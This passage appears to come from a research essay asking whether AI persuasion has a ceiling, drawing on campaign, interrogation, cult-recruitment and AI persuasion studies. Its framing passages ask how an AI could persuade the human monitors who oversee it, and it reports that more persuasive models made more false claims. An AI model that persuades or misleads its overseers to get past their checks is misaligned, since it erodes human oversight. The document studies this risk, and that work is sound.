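The differences between the advertisements' effects don't show whether returns to skill diminish, because nobody measured how much skill went into each advertisement. They were also all made by people campaigns had chosen to hire, so their effects might be similar even if most people's advertisements would do much worse.

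### Can professionals tell what will work?

Some of the better advertisements may have succeeded through luck rather than skill. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked political professionals and members of the public to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than the public, and neither group did much better than chance. Professionals may still write better messages than amateurs, but they apparently can't tell which of the finished messages will succeed.

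Research assistants rated Swayable's advertisements for qualities that academics and campaigners thought important, such as tone, emotion, use of facts and choice of speaker. None of these qualities reliably predicted the effect on voting from one election to the next. Pushiness, meaning how forcefully an advertisement told viewers what to think, came closest to a consistent result. In both sets of 2020 races, pushier advertisements did more to improve opinions of the candidate they favoured, though not voting intentions. If obvious attempts at persuasion put voters off, which is the assumption behind the backfire curve, the pushier advertisements should have done worse. But the assistants often disagreed about what counted as pushy, so this is only mild evidence against backfire.

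Campaigns can make up for poor intuition by testing. Simulations based on the Swayable results suggest that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing alternative advertisements, then broadcast only the winner. A persuader can therefore improve without understanding why its messages work, as long as it can produce many of them and measure what people do after seeing them.

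### Can a different method succeed where ordinary canvassing fails?

The best evidence that method matters comes from deep canvassing. In an ordinary visit, the canvasser asks which issue matters most to the voter and explains why a candidate is good on it. A deep canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without judging and shares a personal story in return. In 2016, Broockman and Kalla reported that a single conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people among voters in Miami, and that the effect lasted at least three months.

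They published a closer test of the method in 2020, on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants. Canvassers who used arguments alone had no detectable effect. When the conversations also included a non-judgmental exchange of stories, hostility fell and was still lower four months later. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, or roughly 4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. Since both kinds of conversation promoted the same cause to the same kind of listener, most of the difference probably came from skill, although exchanging stories may also have taken more time.

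It is less clear which part of the method persuades people. *Listen for a change*, by Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, reports an experiment in which trained canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers varied separately whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and whether the canvasser listened especially well. Good listening increased trust and made people less defensive, according to The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025), but it did not clearly make the conversations more persuasive. Defensiveness may therefore not have been the main obstacle to changing the participants' minds.

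Deep canvassing changed attitudes towards groups of people, which may be easier than changing a vote for president. Its success still shows how a record of failure can mislead, because anyone who had tested only arguments would have concluded that nothing a canvasser said could shift views on immigration. Kalla gave Grossmann a similar example from research on turnout. A 1998 experiment found that mail had almost no effect on whether people voted, but researchers later found that letters using social pressure were a very effective and cheap way to raise turnout.

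### How much do voters resemble gatekeepers?

Voters may be hard to move in a general election because they have a party and have heard the arguments before, neither of which requires them to suspect the speaker of deceiving them. A human monitor who receives an unfamiliar request from an AI system may have no party label to rely on and little information of their own. In those respects the monitor is closer to a voter in a primary, where Working America's canvassers gained 11 points. But a monitor can investigate a claim before deciding, which voters seldom do, and may have to justify the decision to someone else, whereas votes are private. So it is hard to say whether the campaign experiments overstate or understate how easily a monitor would be persuaded.

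The contact was also brief. An advertisement lasts about a minute and a visit perhaps ten, whereas an AI system may work with the same human monitor for months, long enough to learn which arguments that person accepts.

The persuaders in these experiments were all people or campaigns run by people, and the canvassers mostly followed a script. The results therefore can't show which of the three hypothetical curves a persuader more skilled than any human would follow.

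## What do interrogators and cult recruiters achieve with time and control of the setting?

A canvasser gets about ten minutes on a voter's doorstep. An interrogator may have a suspect for a day, a prison camp can hold a captive for years, and a religious group can take a guest to the country for a weekend or a month. If campaigns persuade so few voters because contact is short, these persuaders should do much better. Their listeners range from very wary (prisoners of war and terrorism suspects) to curious (guests at a religious workshop). Many of these persuaders also use threats or confinement, so it is hard to tell how much their arguments contribute.

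### What did Chinese captors get from American prisoners?

During the Korean War, some American prisoners broadcast propaganda for their Chinese captors, and some airmen confessed to waging germ warfare. The journalist Edward Hunter had introduced the word "brainwashing" to English readers in 1950, and many Americans feared that China had found a new way to take over people's minds. Military psychologists and psychiatrists who interviewed returning prisoners found that the captors had often made prisoners comply but had rarely changed their beliefs.

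How successful the captors look depends on whether one counts serious offences or minor collaboration. *POW* (1955), by the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, reports that the enemy captured 7,190 Americans, of whom 4,428 survived. At most 192 survivors, or one in 23, could be charged with serious offences against their comrades or country. Minor collaboration was much more common. The psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted by Global Dashboard, recalled that only a few men avoided it altogether and that most did things that seemed trivial to them at the time. A prisoner might start by admitting that America had faults, then write and sign a list of them, and then read it to a discussion group or on the radio.

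Two of the 23 Americans who had chosen China changed their minds before the deadline, leaving 21, or about one in 200 of the survivors. Mercier doubts that any of them had really converted, and his doubt has some support, since some had informed on other prisoners and feared punishment in the United States.

Refusing to go home is a poor measure of persuasion. More than 14,000 of the Chinese prisoners Chang describes in *The Hijacked War*, about two-thirds of those in United Nations hands, refused to return to Communist China. Many of them had fought for the Nationalists before the Communists took them into their own army, and anti-communist prisoners who controlled the compounds beat and sometimes killed men who wanted to go back.

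The best account of the pressure itself is *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War*, by the Air Force social scientist Albert Biderman. He distinguishes making a prisoner compliant from teaching him what to say. About half of the 235 airmen whom China returned had faced attempts to extract a false confession. The interrogators' ideal prisoner would not only sign a confession but also describe his invented crimes in detail, show remorse, and thank his captors for his new political convictions. Few airmen faced the full pressure, and none of them became this ideal penitent.

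But nobody who faced long and intensive pressure refused everything either. Biderman found complete refusal only in the early stages, or where the attempt was brief, unskilled or cut short by outside events. The other airmen complied in part. Some wrote a confession but wouldn't sign it, and others filled theirs with deliberate contradictions. Any ceiling on conversion was therefore close to zero, but almost everyone complied to some degree. A persuader who wants something from a gatekeeper may need only compliance.

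Biderman also reports that the interrogators' first attempts were mostly inept and that their success tripled with experience. This is rare direct evidence of returns to skill against very wary listeners, although it doesn't separate skill in argument from skill in coercion, and three times a low rate may still be low. He thought police and inquisitors had used the same methods for centuries. The interrogators isolated the prisoner from anyone who might help him resist, exhausted and threatened him, did him occasional favours, and made him obey petty rules. Beatings usually made an attempt fail. Forcing a man to stand at attention for many hours worked better, because the pain seemed to come from his own body and he spent his strength fighting himself.

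Biderman notes that North Korean interrogators, who simply told airmen what to confess to, got false confessions faster than Chinese interrogators, who used more elaborate methods.

Other prisoners also affected how well a man resisted. Schein concluded from his interviews that the indoctrination was not very effective, but that the captors were good at breaking up prisoners' groups, so men collaborated without changing their politics. Groups that survived could protect their members. In *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War*, Qu describes how many American prisoners rallied around the Ku Klux Klan to resist indoctrination.

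Some civilians had a longer and more intense experience. For *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker interviewed 15 people from a group of Westerners in China, some of whom had spent three to five years in prison there. A few came out insisting that they really had been spies and that China had treated them leniently. These prisoners shared crowded cells with Chinese inmates who criticised them constantly. When one accusation failed, the judge would try others until he found one that the prisoner struggled to refute.

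One man resisted his captors for two years. He then remembered finding someone dead of starvation on a friend's doorstep, and realised that he had mostly felt annoyed at having his day spoiled. He came to see himself as selfish, and eventually accepted that he was guilty of espionage, although he had never been a spy in any ordinary sense. His captors led him to this false conclusion by starting from something true, which was harder for him to reject than an outright lie would have been.

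Schein and colleagues chose people who had experienced the programme at full intensity, so we can't estimate from their 15 cases how often it worked. They report that almost everyone released from mainland China had made some kind of confession, but that lasting changes of attitude were very rare. Small refusals may have helped some prisoners to hold out. One priest refused to bow his head as the rules required, and felt that keeping his dignity gave him strength. But his guards never punished him for it, and stricter guards might have got a different result.

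### How often do suspects confess to the police?

Police interrogators have hours instead of years, and the law limits what they can do. Suspects know the police want a confession, and they usually have a strong reason not to give one, yet about half confess.

Interrogators mostly follow one of two approaches. In the accusatorial approach, which is common in the United States, the interrogator assumes the suspect is guilty, cuts off denials, may exaggerate or invent evidence, and offers excuses that make confessing easier. In the information-gathering approach, which police in England and Wales adopted in the 1990s, the interviewer asks open questions, lets the suspect give a full account, and only then raises contradictions. Interviewers who use this approach are not allowed to lie about the evidence.

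Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2014), in *Accusatorial and information-gathering interrogation methods and their effects*, found only five field studies that linked the interviewer's methods to confessions. Four of them had these overall rates:

| Where | Interrogations | Suspects who made a full or partial confession |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Canada, mostly serious crimes against people | 44 | 50% |
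| Northern California | 182 | 64% |
| London | 160 | 58% |
| A large British police force | 80 | 39% |

*Rates from Meissner and colleagues. The California figure counts any admission of guilt.*

These rates are hundreds of times higher than the rate for late campaign contacts, which persuade one voter in 800, but they don't show that interrogators are hundreds of times more persuasive. Many suspects are guilty, know the police have evidence, and may have decided to confess before anyone questions them.

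The criminologist John Baldwin studied 600 recorded interviews with suspects in England and reported in 1993 that only 20 suspects had completely changed their story during the interview. He credited the interviewer's persuasion in nine of those cases, or 1.5% of all the interviews. Better interviewers might have persuaded more suspects, since Baldwin thought many of those he watched were poor at their job.

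The strength of the evidence seems to matter much more. In a study published in 1992, Stephen Moston, Geoffrey Stephenson and Thomas Williamson examined more than 1,000 London cases. About two-thirds of suspects confessed when the evidence was strong, and about one in ten when it was weak. About half of the suspects without legal advice confessed, compared with fewer than a third of those who had it. Legal advice may not explain the whole gap, because suspects who ask for a lawyer may already be less willing to talk.

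Most research on interrogation can't separate these influences from skill. Of the 34 field studies that Meissner and colleagues examined in detail, only eight tried to record how strong the evidence was. In the five studies they could analyse, both main approaches were associated with far more confessions than expected by chance, while plain questioning had no clear effect. But interrogators may choose different methods when their case is strong, so some of the apparent effect of method could be due to the evidence.

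### Why do innocent people confess?

Innocent suspects are a much better test of whether persuasion has a ceiling, because confessing is against their interests and they usually know the accusation is false. In real cases, nobody can be sure which suspects are innocent, so researchers stage offences in laboratories, where they know who did what.

*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 such experiments, mostly with American college students. Accusatorial methods multiplied the odds of a false confession by about 3.0 compared with plain questioning, and by about 4.4 compared with information-gathering. If 10% of innocent people would confess under plain questioning, tripling the odds would raise the figure to 25%. Information-gathering multiplied the odds of a true confession by about 2.4 compared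 with plain questioning, with no sign of an increase in false ones. It therefore made interviewers more persuasive mainly with people who had something to confess.

The psychologist Saul Kassin has done much of the research on how this happens. In 1996 he and Katherine Kiechel asked 79 students to type characters that someone read aloud, and warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The computer then crashed whatever they did, and the researchers asked them to sign a confession. When the pace was slow and nobody claimed to have seen anything, 35% signed. When the pace was fast and a supposed witness said she had seen them press the key, all of them signed. About two-thirds of that group later told another person, when the experimenter seemed to be out of earshot, that they had caused the crash, which suggests that they believed it, unlike most of the prisoners in Korea.

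A success rate of 100% shows no sign of a ceiling, but these students weren't very wary. They had no reason to suspect a trick, had little to lose by signing, and couldn't be certain that a finger hadn't slipped. Catlin and colleagues describe a later experiment in which researchers accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, again with a false witness for some of them. Nobody confessed. People know whether they have broken a lamp, and that certainty may have protected these students better than suspicion would have.

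Students in another experiment had more at stake. In 2005, Melissa Russano and colleagues accused 330 students of cheating on a test, after an accomplice had tempted half of them into cheating. The interrogator used no special tactic, offered a deal, made sympathetic excuses for cheating, or combined the deal with the excuses.

| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed |
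|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 6% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% |
| Sympathetic excuses | 81% | 18% |
| Both | 87% | 43% |

A second tactic added little among the guilty, because the first was already enough for most of them, but among the innocent the two together had a much larger effect than either alone. The offset curve predicts this pattern, with returns still growing while success is below half. The result also rules out a ceiling of a few per cent for students like these. The figures call for caution, because each comes from only about 40 people. A deal also works more as an incentive than as an argument, so the rise from 6% to 18% with sympathetic excuses alone is a fairer estimate of what talking achieved.

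Real interrogations have produced false confessions to the most serious crimes. After several days of questioning, Medell Banks of Alabama confessed that his estranged wife had given birth to a living child and that he had buried the body. Two years after his conviction, doctors established that she could not have been pregnant. Catlin and colleagues cite the American registry of exonerations, in which 12% of more than 3,500 known wrongful convictions involved a false confession. In a European registry of 123 cases, the share is 35%.

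The registries show that people sometimes confess falsely even when they know the truth and have every reason to refuse. They can't be used to work out how often innocent people confess, because nobody counts the innocent suspects who held out and went home. The length of the interrogation seems to be part of the reason innocent people confess. In 2004, Steven Drizin and Richard Leo collected 125 proven false confessions, and where they could find the length of the interrogation, the average was about 16 hours. American police estimate that an ordinary interrogation takes less than two.

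These cases are the strongest evidence against a safe ceiling on persuasion, but they mix persuasion with coercion. Suspects in custody can't leave, and they may be tired, frightened and facing a long sentence. A gatekeeper who can hang up and go home is under much less pressure. People who check a confession later are also free to walk away, yet they still judge it badly. Kassin and colleagues recorded prisoners confessing to their real crimes and to invented ones, then asked students and police officers which confessions were true. The police were more confident than the students, but no more accurate.

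### Can skill win over suspects who expect an interrogation?

Terrorism suspects are among the wariest people any persuader meets. Some terrorist organisations teach their members how to behave under questioning, for example by staying silent or claiming to remember nothing. If wariness and preparation made skill useless, skilled interrogators should do no better than unskilled ones with these suspects.

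The psychologist Laurence Alison and his team persuaded British police to let them study recordings of such interviews. Alison, Alison and colleagues (2013), in *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, observed 58 interrogators at work. Surmon-Böhr, Alison and colleagues (2020), in *The right to silence and the permission to talk*, analysed 804 tapes of interviews with 75 suspects. They scored each interviewer on skills that addiction counsellors use, such as listening, summarising what the person said, showing empathy, and leaving the choice to them. Suspects engaged more when interviewers used these skills, and those who engaged more disclosed more.

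Interviewers who did the opposite made suspects much less cooperative. In the University of Liverpool's *Compassionate approach to interrogation more effective, study shows*, Alison gives the example of a suspect who is considering talking until the interviewer tells him that talking is in his best interest. He then refuses, to protect his freedom to choose. This resembles the backfire curve, but the pressure backfired on less skilled interviewers, and skilled ones avoided the problem by not pressing. That is a reason to expect higher returns to skill with wary listeners.

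Skill in these interviews was partly a matter of adapting. CREST's *Building good rapport in interviews*, an account of the team's work with recordings of 29 convicted terrorists, reports that the best interviewers responded to the suspect's mood and had a wide range of styles, while rigid ones increased resistance. Surmon-Bohr (2021), in *Examining Rapport Based Approaches with High Value Suspects*, found that a compassionate attitude mattered far more than any particular tactic. She also found that the benefits of rapport carried over between interviews on the same day, but that interviewers had to rebuild it the next morning. A night away from the interviewer may have restored some of the suspects' resistance.

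None of these studies assigned suspects to interviewers at random, and it is easier to be warm towards someone who is already talking, so some of the cooperation may have caused the rapport. The suspects also gave up information, which doesn't require them to change their minds about anything. Experiments could settle what caused what, but Palo Alto University's *The virtue of similarity* quotes researchers who found only a handful that tested rapport on reluctant interviewees.

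Training studies come a little closer to isolating skill. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues gave 43 American investigators five days of training in rapport and questioning, and compared their interrogations of real suspects before and after. The investigators used the recommended techniques more often after training, and use of the techniques was associated with more cooperation, disclosure and confessions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the cases before and after training may have differed in other ways. Taken with Baldwin's nine cases in 600, it suggests that ordinary interviewers change few minds but could do better.

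### How many workshop guests joined the Unification Church?

In the 1970s, worried parents and some psychologists began to accuse new religious movements of brainwashing. The best-known target was the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies after its founder, the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. Its recruiters invited young people to residential workshops, where they heard lectures and spent almost all day with friendly members. Guests were probably less wary than prisoners or suspects. Many came out of curiosity, and in California some recruiters didn't tell guests which organisation they were visiting.

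Most guests at the workshops did not join, which suggests that the workshops could not overpower ordinary resistance. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended workshops in the London area in 1979 (*The Making of a Moonie*, 1984). About nine in ten did not join. Most of those who did soon left, and after two years fewer than one in 20 of the original guests were still members. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter got a similar result in the United States. Of the 104 guests in his study, published in 1980, 74 left after the first weekend, another 21 left during the following weeks, and nine joined.

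One in ten is an impressive rate for a decision to give up one's home and career, but it covers only guests, who had already selected themselves several times over. Most people whom recruiters approached in the street walked on, and most of those who stopped to talk never went to a workshop. The guests who stayed for a second week chose to do so after seeing the first. If, for example, one in 100 of the people approached agreed to attend, a joining rate of 10% among guests would be one in 1,000 of the people approached. If 4% of guests were still members two years later, that would be one in 2,500.

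Barker also checked whether the church was selectively recruiting people who were easily influenced. She compared joiners with workshop guests who didn't join and with people of similar age and background who had never been to a workshop. The guests who seemed most suggestible tended either not to join or to leave soon afterwards. The church seems to have kept people who were already looking for something it offered.

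In Galanter's comparison, the 21 guests who left late had felt about as close to the group as the nine who joined, and had accepted its teachings to a similar degree. The main difference was that the joiners had weaker ties to friends and family outside the group. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a recruiter could convince guests of the teachings and still lose them because of their ties to people at home.

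Neither study can show how much a better recruiter would have achieved. Nobody randomly assigned guests to good and bad recruiters, or sent a comparable group to a weekend with the same people but no religious message.

### Why did scholars turn against the brainwashing theory?

Because rates of joining were low and rates of leaving were high, most sociologists of religion concluded that brainwashing was a poor explanation of conversion. The theory drew its authority from the Korean War, but researchers had found little change of belief even among prisoners there, and most new religions could not lock anyone in. Much of the testimony for the theory came from former members whose families had hired "deprogrammers" to remove them, sometimes by force. Deprogramming was itself intense persuasion, and it taught these former members to see themselves as victims of the group's earlier persuasion.

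Professional bodies and courts also became sceptical. In 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to accept a report by the psychologist Margaret Singer's task force on "deceptive and indirect" persuasion, because the report lacked scientific rigour. The association added that it didn't have enough information to take a position on the subject. In 1990 a federal court in California refused to let Singer testify about brainwashing in a criminal trial, and other courts followed.

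A minority of scholars still defend a version of the theory. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that brainwashing explains why some people stay in a group, and was never meant to explain why they join. In his view, an intense group can make leaving so painful that members no longer feel free to do it. Barker's joining rates don't test this claim. The number of members who left on their own is evidence against it as a general account of such groups, but it could still be true of the few who stayed for many years.

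### Do friends convert more people than missionaries do?

The clearest evidence that relationships matter more than eloquence comes from Mormon missionaries. In 1980 the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge published records from the church's mission in Washington State for 1976–77. About one contact in 1,000 led to a conversion when missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, compared with about half when they met someone in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

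The missionaries had the same training and taught the same lessons in both settings, so their skill can't explain a 500-fold difference. The strangers at the door were moderately wary, since they could see what the missionaries wanted. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of a friendly setting. Someone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is usually interested already. Stark and Bainbridge describe church advice that members should befriend their neighbours before bringing up religion, so the friend had often done most of the persuading by the time the missionaries arrived.

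A friend has advantages over a stranger with better arguments. Listeners have less reason to suspect a friend's motives, and the friend has months to learn what matters to them. Joining also brings converts closer to people they like, whatever they think of the doctrine. Friendships can also work against a persuader, as they did for Galanter's late leavers and for the prisoners who resisted as a group. This may be why Biderman put isolation first on his list of the captors' methods. But no experiment has varied these ties at random, so people who are ready to convert may also tend to drift away from their old friends.

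If companionship matters this much, whether an AI could out-recruit the best cult leaders depends on more than how well it argues. The long-term AI companion, which Barnes left out of the evolutionary argument, may then be the more worrying case.

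## How much does extra skill add when an AI persuades a willing listener?

Missionaries win more converts in a friend's living room than on a stranger's doorstep, and suspects confess more often when the evidence against them is strong, so it is hard to tell from such cases what skill adds by itself. Experiments with AI can isolate the effect of skill better, because researchers can give every persuader the same kind of listener, the same time and the same case to argue. They can also change one feature of an AI system and keep the rest the same.

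The listeners in these experiments signed up for paid online surveys, nobody warned them to be on their guard, and a bad opinion about the minimum wage would do them no harm. Many disagreed with the persuader at the start, but they had no particular reason to suspect the persuader's motives. The experiments therefore measure returns to skill among listeners who are barely wary.

### Early experiments found a tie

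Until recently, AI seemed no better at persuasion than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), though results varied between studies much more than chance would explain. With the studies added in order of date, the running average moved from a small human lead to a tie.

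Most of the persuaders in that analysis were weak by current standards. The search for studies ended in May 2025, the oldest model was GPT-3, and in most comparisons the AI wrote a single message and had no chance to answer objections. Hölbling and colleagues found some sign that AI did better in conversation, but they had only 12 estimates and warn that their analysis may have fitted noise.

### A contest between AI and expert persuaders

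By 2026 AI was clearly ahead of skilled humans at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest contest between the two from October 2025 to May 2026, in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners. The first three experiments measured how far listeners' agreement with a British policy shifted on a 0–100 scale, compared with a control group that had a non-political chat. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether their partner was a person or a machine. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes, though listeners could leave after the second turn.

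The human experts came from three groups. Some were ordinary survey-takers who had advanced through four rounds of an online persuasion tournament. Others had debated at world championships. They researched their issues in advance, held about five practice conversations each, and could win bonuses of £1,000. The third group were professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and had a week to prepare.

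| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | 13.9 |

*Shifts in percentage points compared with the control group, from Hackenburg and colleagues. The canvassers took part in a separate experiment, in which AI led them by 5.9 points.*

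Listeners could still move a good deal further after human persuaders had levelled off. AI added 4.2 points to the best human result, almost as much as the whole gap between a random layperson and a coached debater. The rows of this table aren't equal units of skill, but the human results alone would probably have suggested diminishing returns. Tournament winners beat random laypeople by 2.5 points, while debaters who had competed at world championships beat the tournament winners by only about one.

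To help them catch up, debaters were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them, reviewing their own results, and seeing what the AI would have written at key moments. Their average rose from 8.3 to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

Individual persuaders within each group also differed very little, and none of them did better than the AI. Each debater held only about 18 conversations, so some would have looked better than others by luck. After allowing for this, Hackenburg and colleagues could detect no real differences between the debaters. To be cautious, they assumed that the debaters varied as much as persuaders in the other groups, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. On that assumption, a debater better than about 98% of the others would shift listeners by 9.7 points, and the AI's result is eight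 standard deviations above the debaters' average.

If people differ so little, the history of human persuasion covers only a narrow range of skill, and the tournament winners' results are harder to explain by natural talent. The winners were more than three standard deviations better than random laypeople. Selection alone could hardly have found 87 people that far above average, so the practice and the prizes probably helped.

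### AI's lead came from how much it could say

Debaters took about a minute and a half to reply and wrote about 54 words per message, while the AI replied in under a second and wrote 294. To test whether this difference in speed and length explained the AI's lead, the researchers made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 55 words. The models didn't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted it each day until the average length matched the debaters'.

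The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal one, which made it about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Writing speed is a skill, so the AI's win still counts, but at the same speed and length it argued only about as well as a very good human. The contest rules may have widened the gap in speed, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text and had to wait for the listener's reply before they started typing.

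Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput mattered because it let the AI make more factual claims. Normal AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. It also predicted which groups of humans were more persuasive. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders.

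The listeners' ratings fit this account. When the AI had to slow down, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their enjoyment and their sense that the AI understood them fell by about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human. Warmth doesn't seem to have been a good substitute for information among the human persuaders either. They said they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these were no more persuasive than the others.

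Claims didn't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied. Sperber and colleagues argue that people check what they hear against what they already know. That check can't have caught much here, perhaps because the listeners knew little about the policies and had no strong reason to look anything up.

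This evidence doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. Slowing the AI also changed the length of its messages and the number of claims it made, and long, rapid messages leave a listener less time to think of objections. Even if the claims did matter, they could have worked in several ways. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. The number of claims might also make a case look strong. A wary listener who knew about this last effect could ignore the number, but would find it harder to guard against a persuader who tries 37 arguments and needs only one to work.

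### AI also raised more money

The fourth experiment measured donations, because agreeing with a policy on a survey is easy. Listeners talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

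The AI's lead was smaller on whether people gave at all. The share who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, while the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 pence higher. Much of the AI's advantage therefore came from getting willing donors to give more. The difference in the share who gave is more relevant to a gatekeeper, who usually has to say yes or no. The canvassers were also working in text, which they may have found less familiar than talking on a doorstep, and the donors were giving from a bonus they had only just received.

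### Most of the effect wore off within a year

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the listeners again. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. In the conversations followed up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about giving roughly four and a half months later.

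Even a small effect that lasts ten months is evidence that some people changed their minds and weren't just pleasing the researchers. It also counts against the idea that the AI succeeded only by overwhelming people. Psychologists generally expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster, but 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. Still, a single conversation does much less to shift public opinion than its immediate effect would suggest.

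### How much does a bigger model help?

An AI system can become more persuasive in several ways, and size was the first that researchers examined closely. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 models write short arguments about ten American policies and showed the arguments to thousands of the 25,982 people in their survey. The models ranged from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to at least 300 billion.

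A model of average size shifted opinion by 5.8 points, and each tenfold increase in size was associated with about 2.9 points more. Returns to size therefore diminish, because going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion takes ten times as many added parameters as going from 0.7 billion to 7 billion, for the same gain. Returns may diminish even faster among the largest models, since Claude 3 Opus, one of the two leading models in the test, was not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

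The researchers then extrapolated to larger models. Their best-fitting curve implied that a model ten times larger than one with 300 billion parameters would gain less than one point, and a model 100 times larger about 1.25 points. Another curve, which fitted somewhat worse, allowed gains of perhaps 5 points. All these predictions are for writing a single message of about 200 words, which the best models could already do well.

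Conversation gives a persuader more opportunities than a single message does. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models talk to 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. A single message from one of the models, GPT-4.5, moved opinion by 6.9 points, and conversation added another 3.6. By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The levers study deserves more weight because it was much larger.

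Larger models were also more persuasive in conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Among finished commercial models, however, size made no reliable difference. Developers' post-training, a stage after the main training that shapes how a model behaves, seems to have mattered more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimate that a model would need more than 100 times the computing power to gain as much from size alone.

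General ability may predict a model's persuasiveness better than size does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises experiments on nine controversial topics, in which more capable models were much more successful at persuading people. The less persuasive models tended to provoke neutral or negative reactions, and often left people more attached to their original view. As in the interviews with terrorism suspects, clumsy persuasion backfired, whereas the backfire curve assumes that visibly skilled persuasion does.

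### What do training, instructions and personal details add?

The levers study also tested ways to make an existing model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each reply would change a listener's mind. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's mind most. The researchers also gave models different instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or use facts and evidence, and gave some models personal details about the listener.

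| Change | Extra shift | Shift without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Picking the best of several replies, freely available models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Picking the best of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal details about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

*Percentage points, from the levers study. The first row is a prediction for models larger than any in the study.*

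In the preprint of the study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report that picking the best reply raised the effect of a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9. That made the model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made them barely more persuasive.

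Personal details helped less than many people had feared, adding no more than one point under any of the methods tested. In earlier work, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's messages were no more persuasive when it tailored them to the reader, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring either. If the same arguments work about equally well on most people, a persuader gains little from knowing whom it is talking to. However, these models knew only some basic facts about each person and some of their opinions, and an AI companion that had talked to someone for months would know far more.

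Models told to use deep canvassing were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible, although the method had helped human canvassers reduce hostility towards immigrants. The models may have been bad at it, or people may care less about sympathy from a machine. The topics also differed, since most of the AI conversations were about policies rather than attitudes towards a group of people.

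### More persuasive models made more false claims

The instruction to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight the researchers tried, but it made some of the best models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the others. Picking the most persuasive reply also made the freely available models slightly less accurate. The March 2025 update that made GPT-4o much more persuasive lowered its accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

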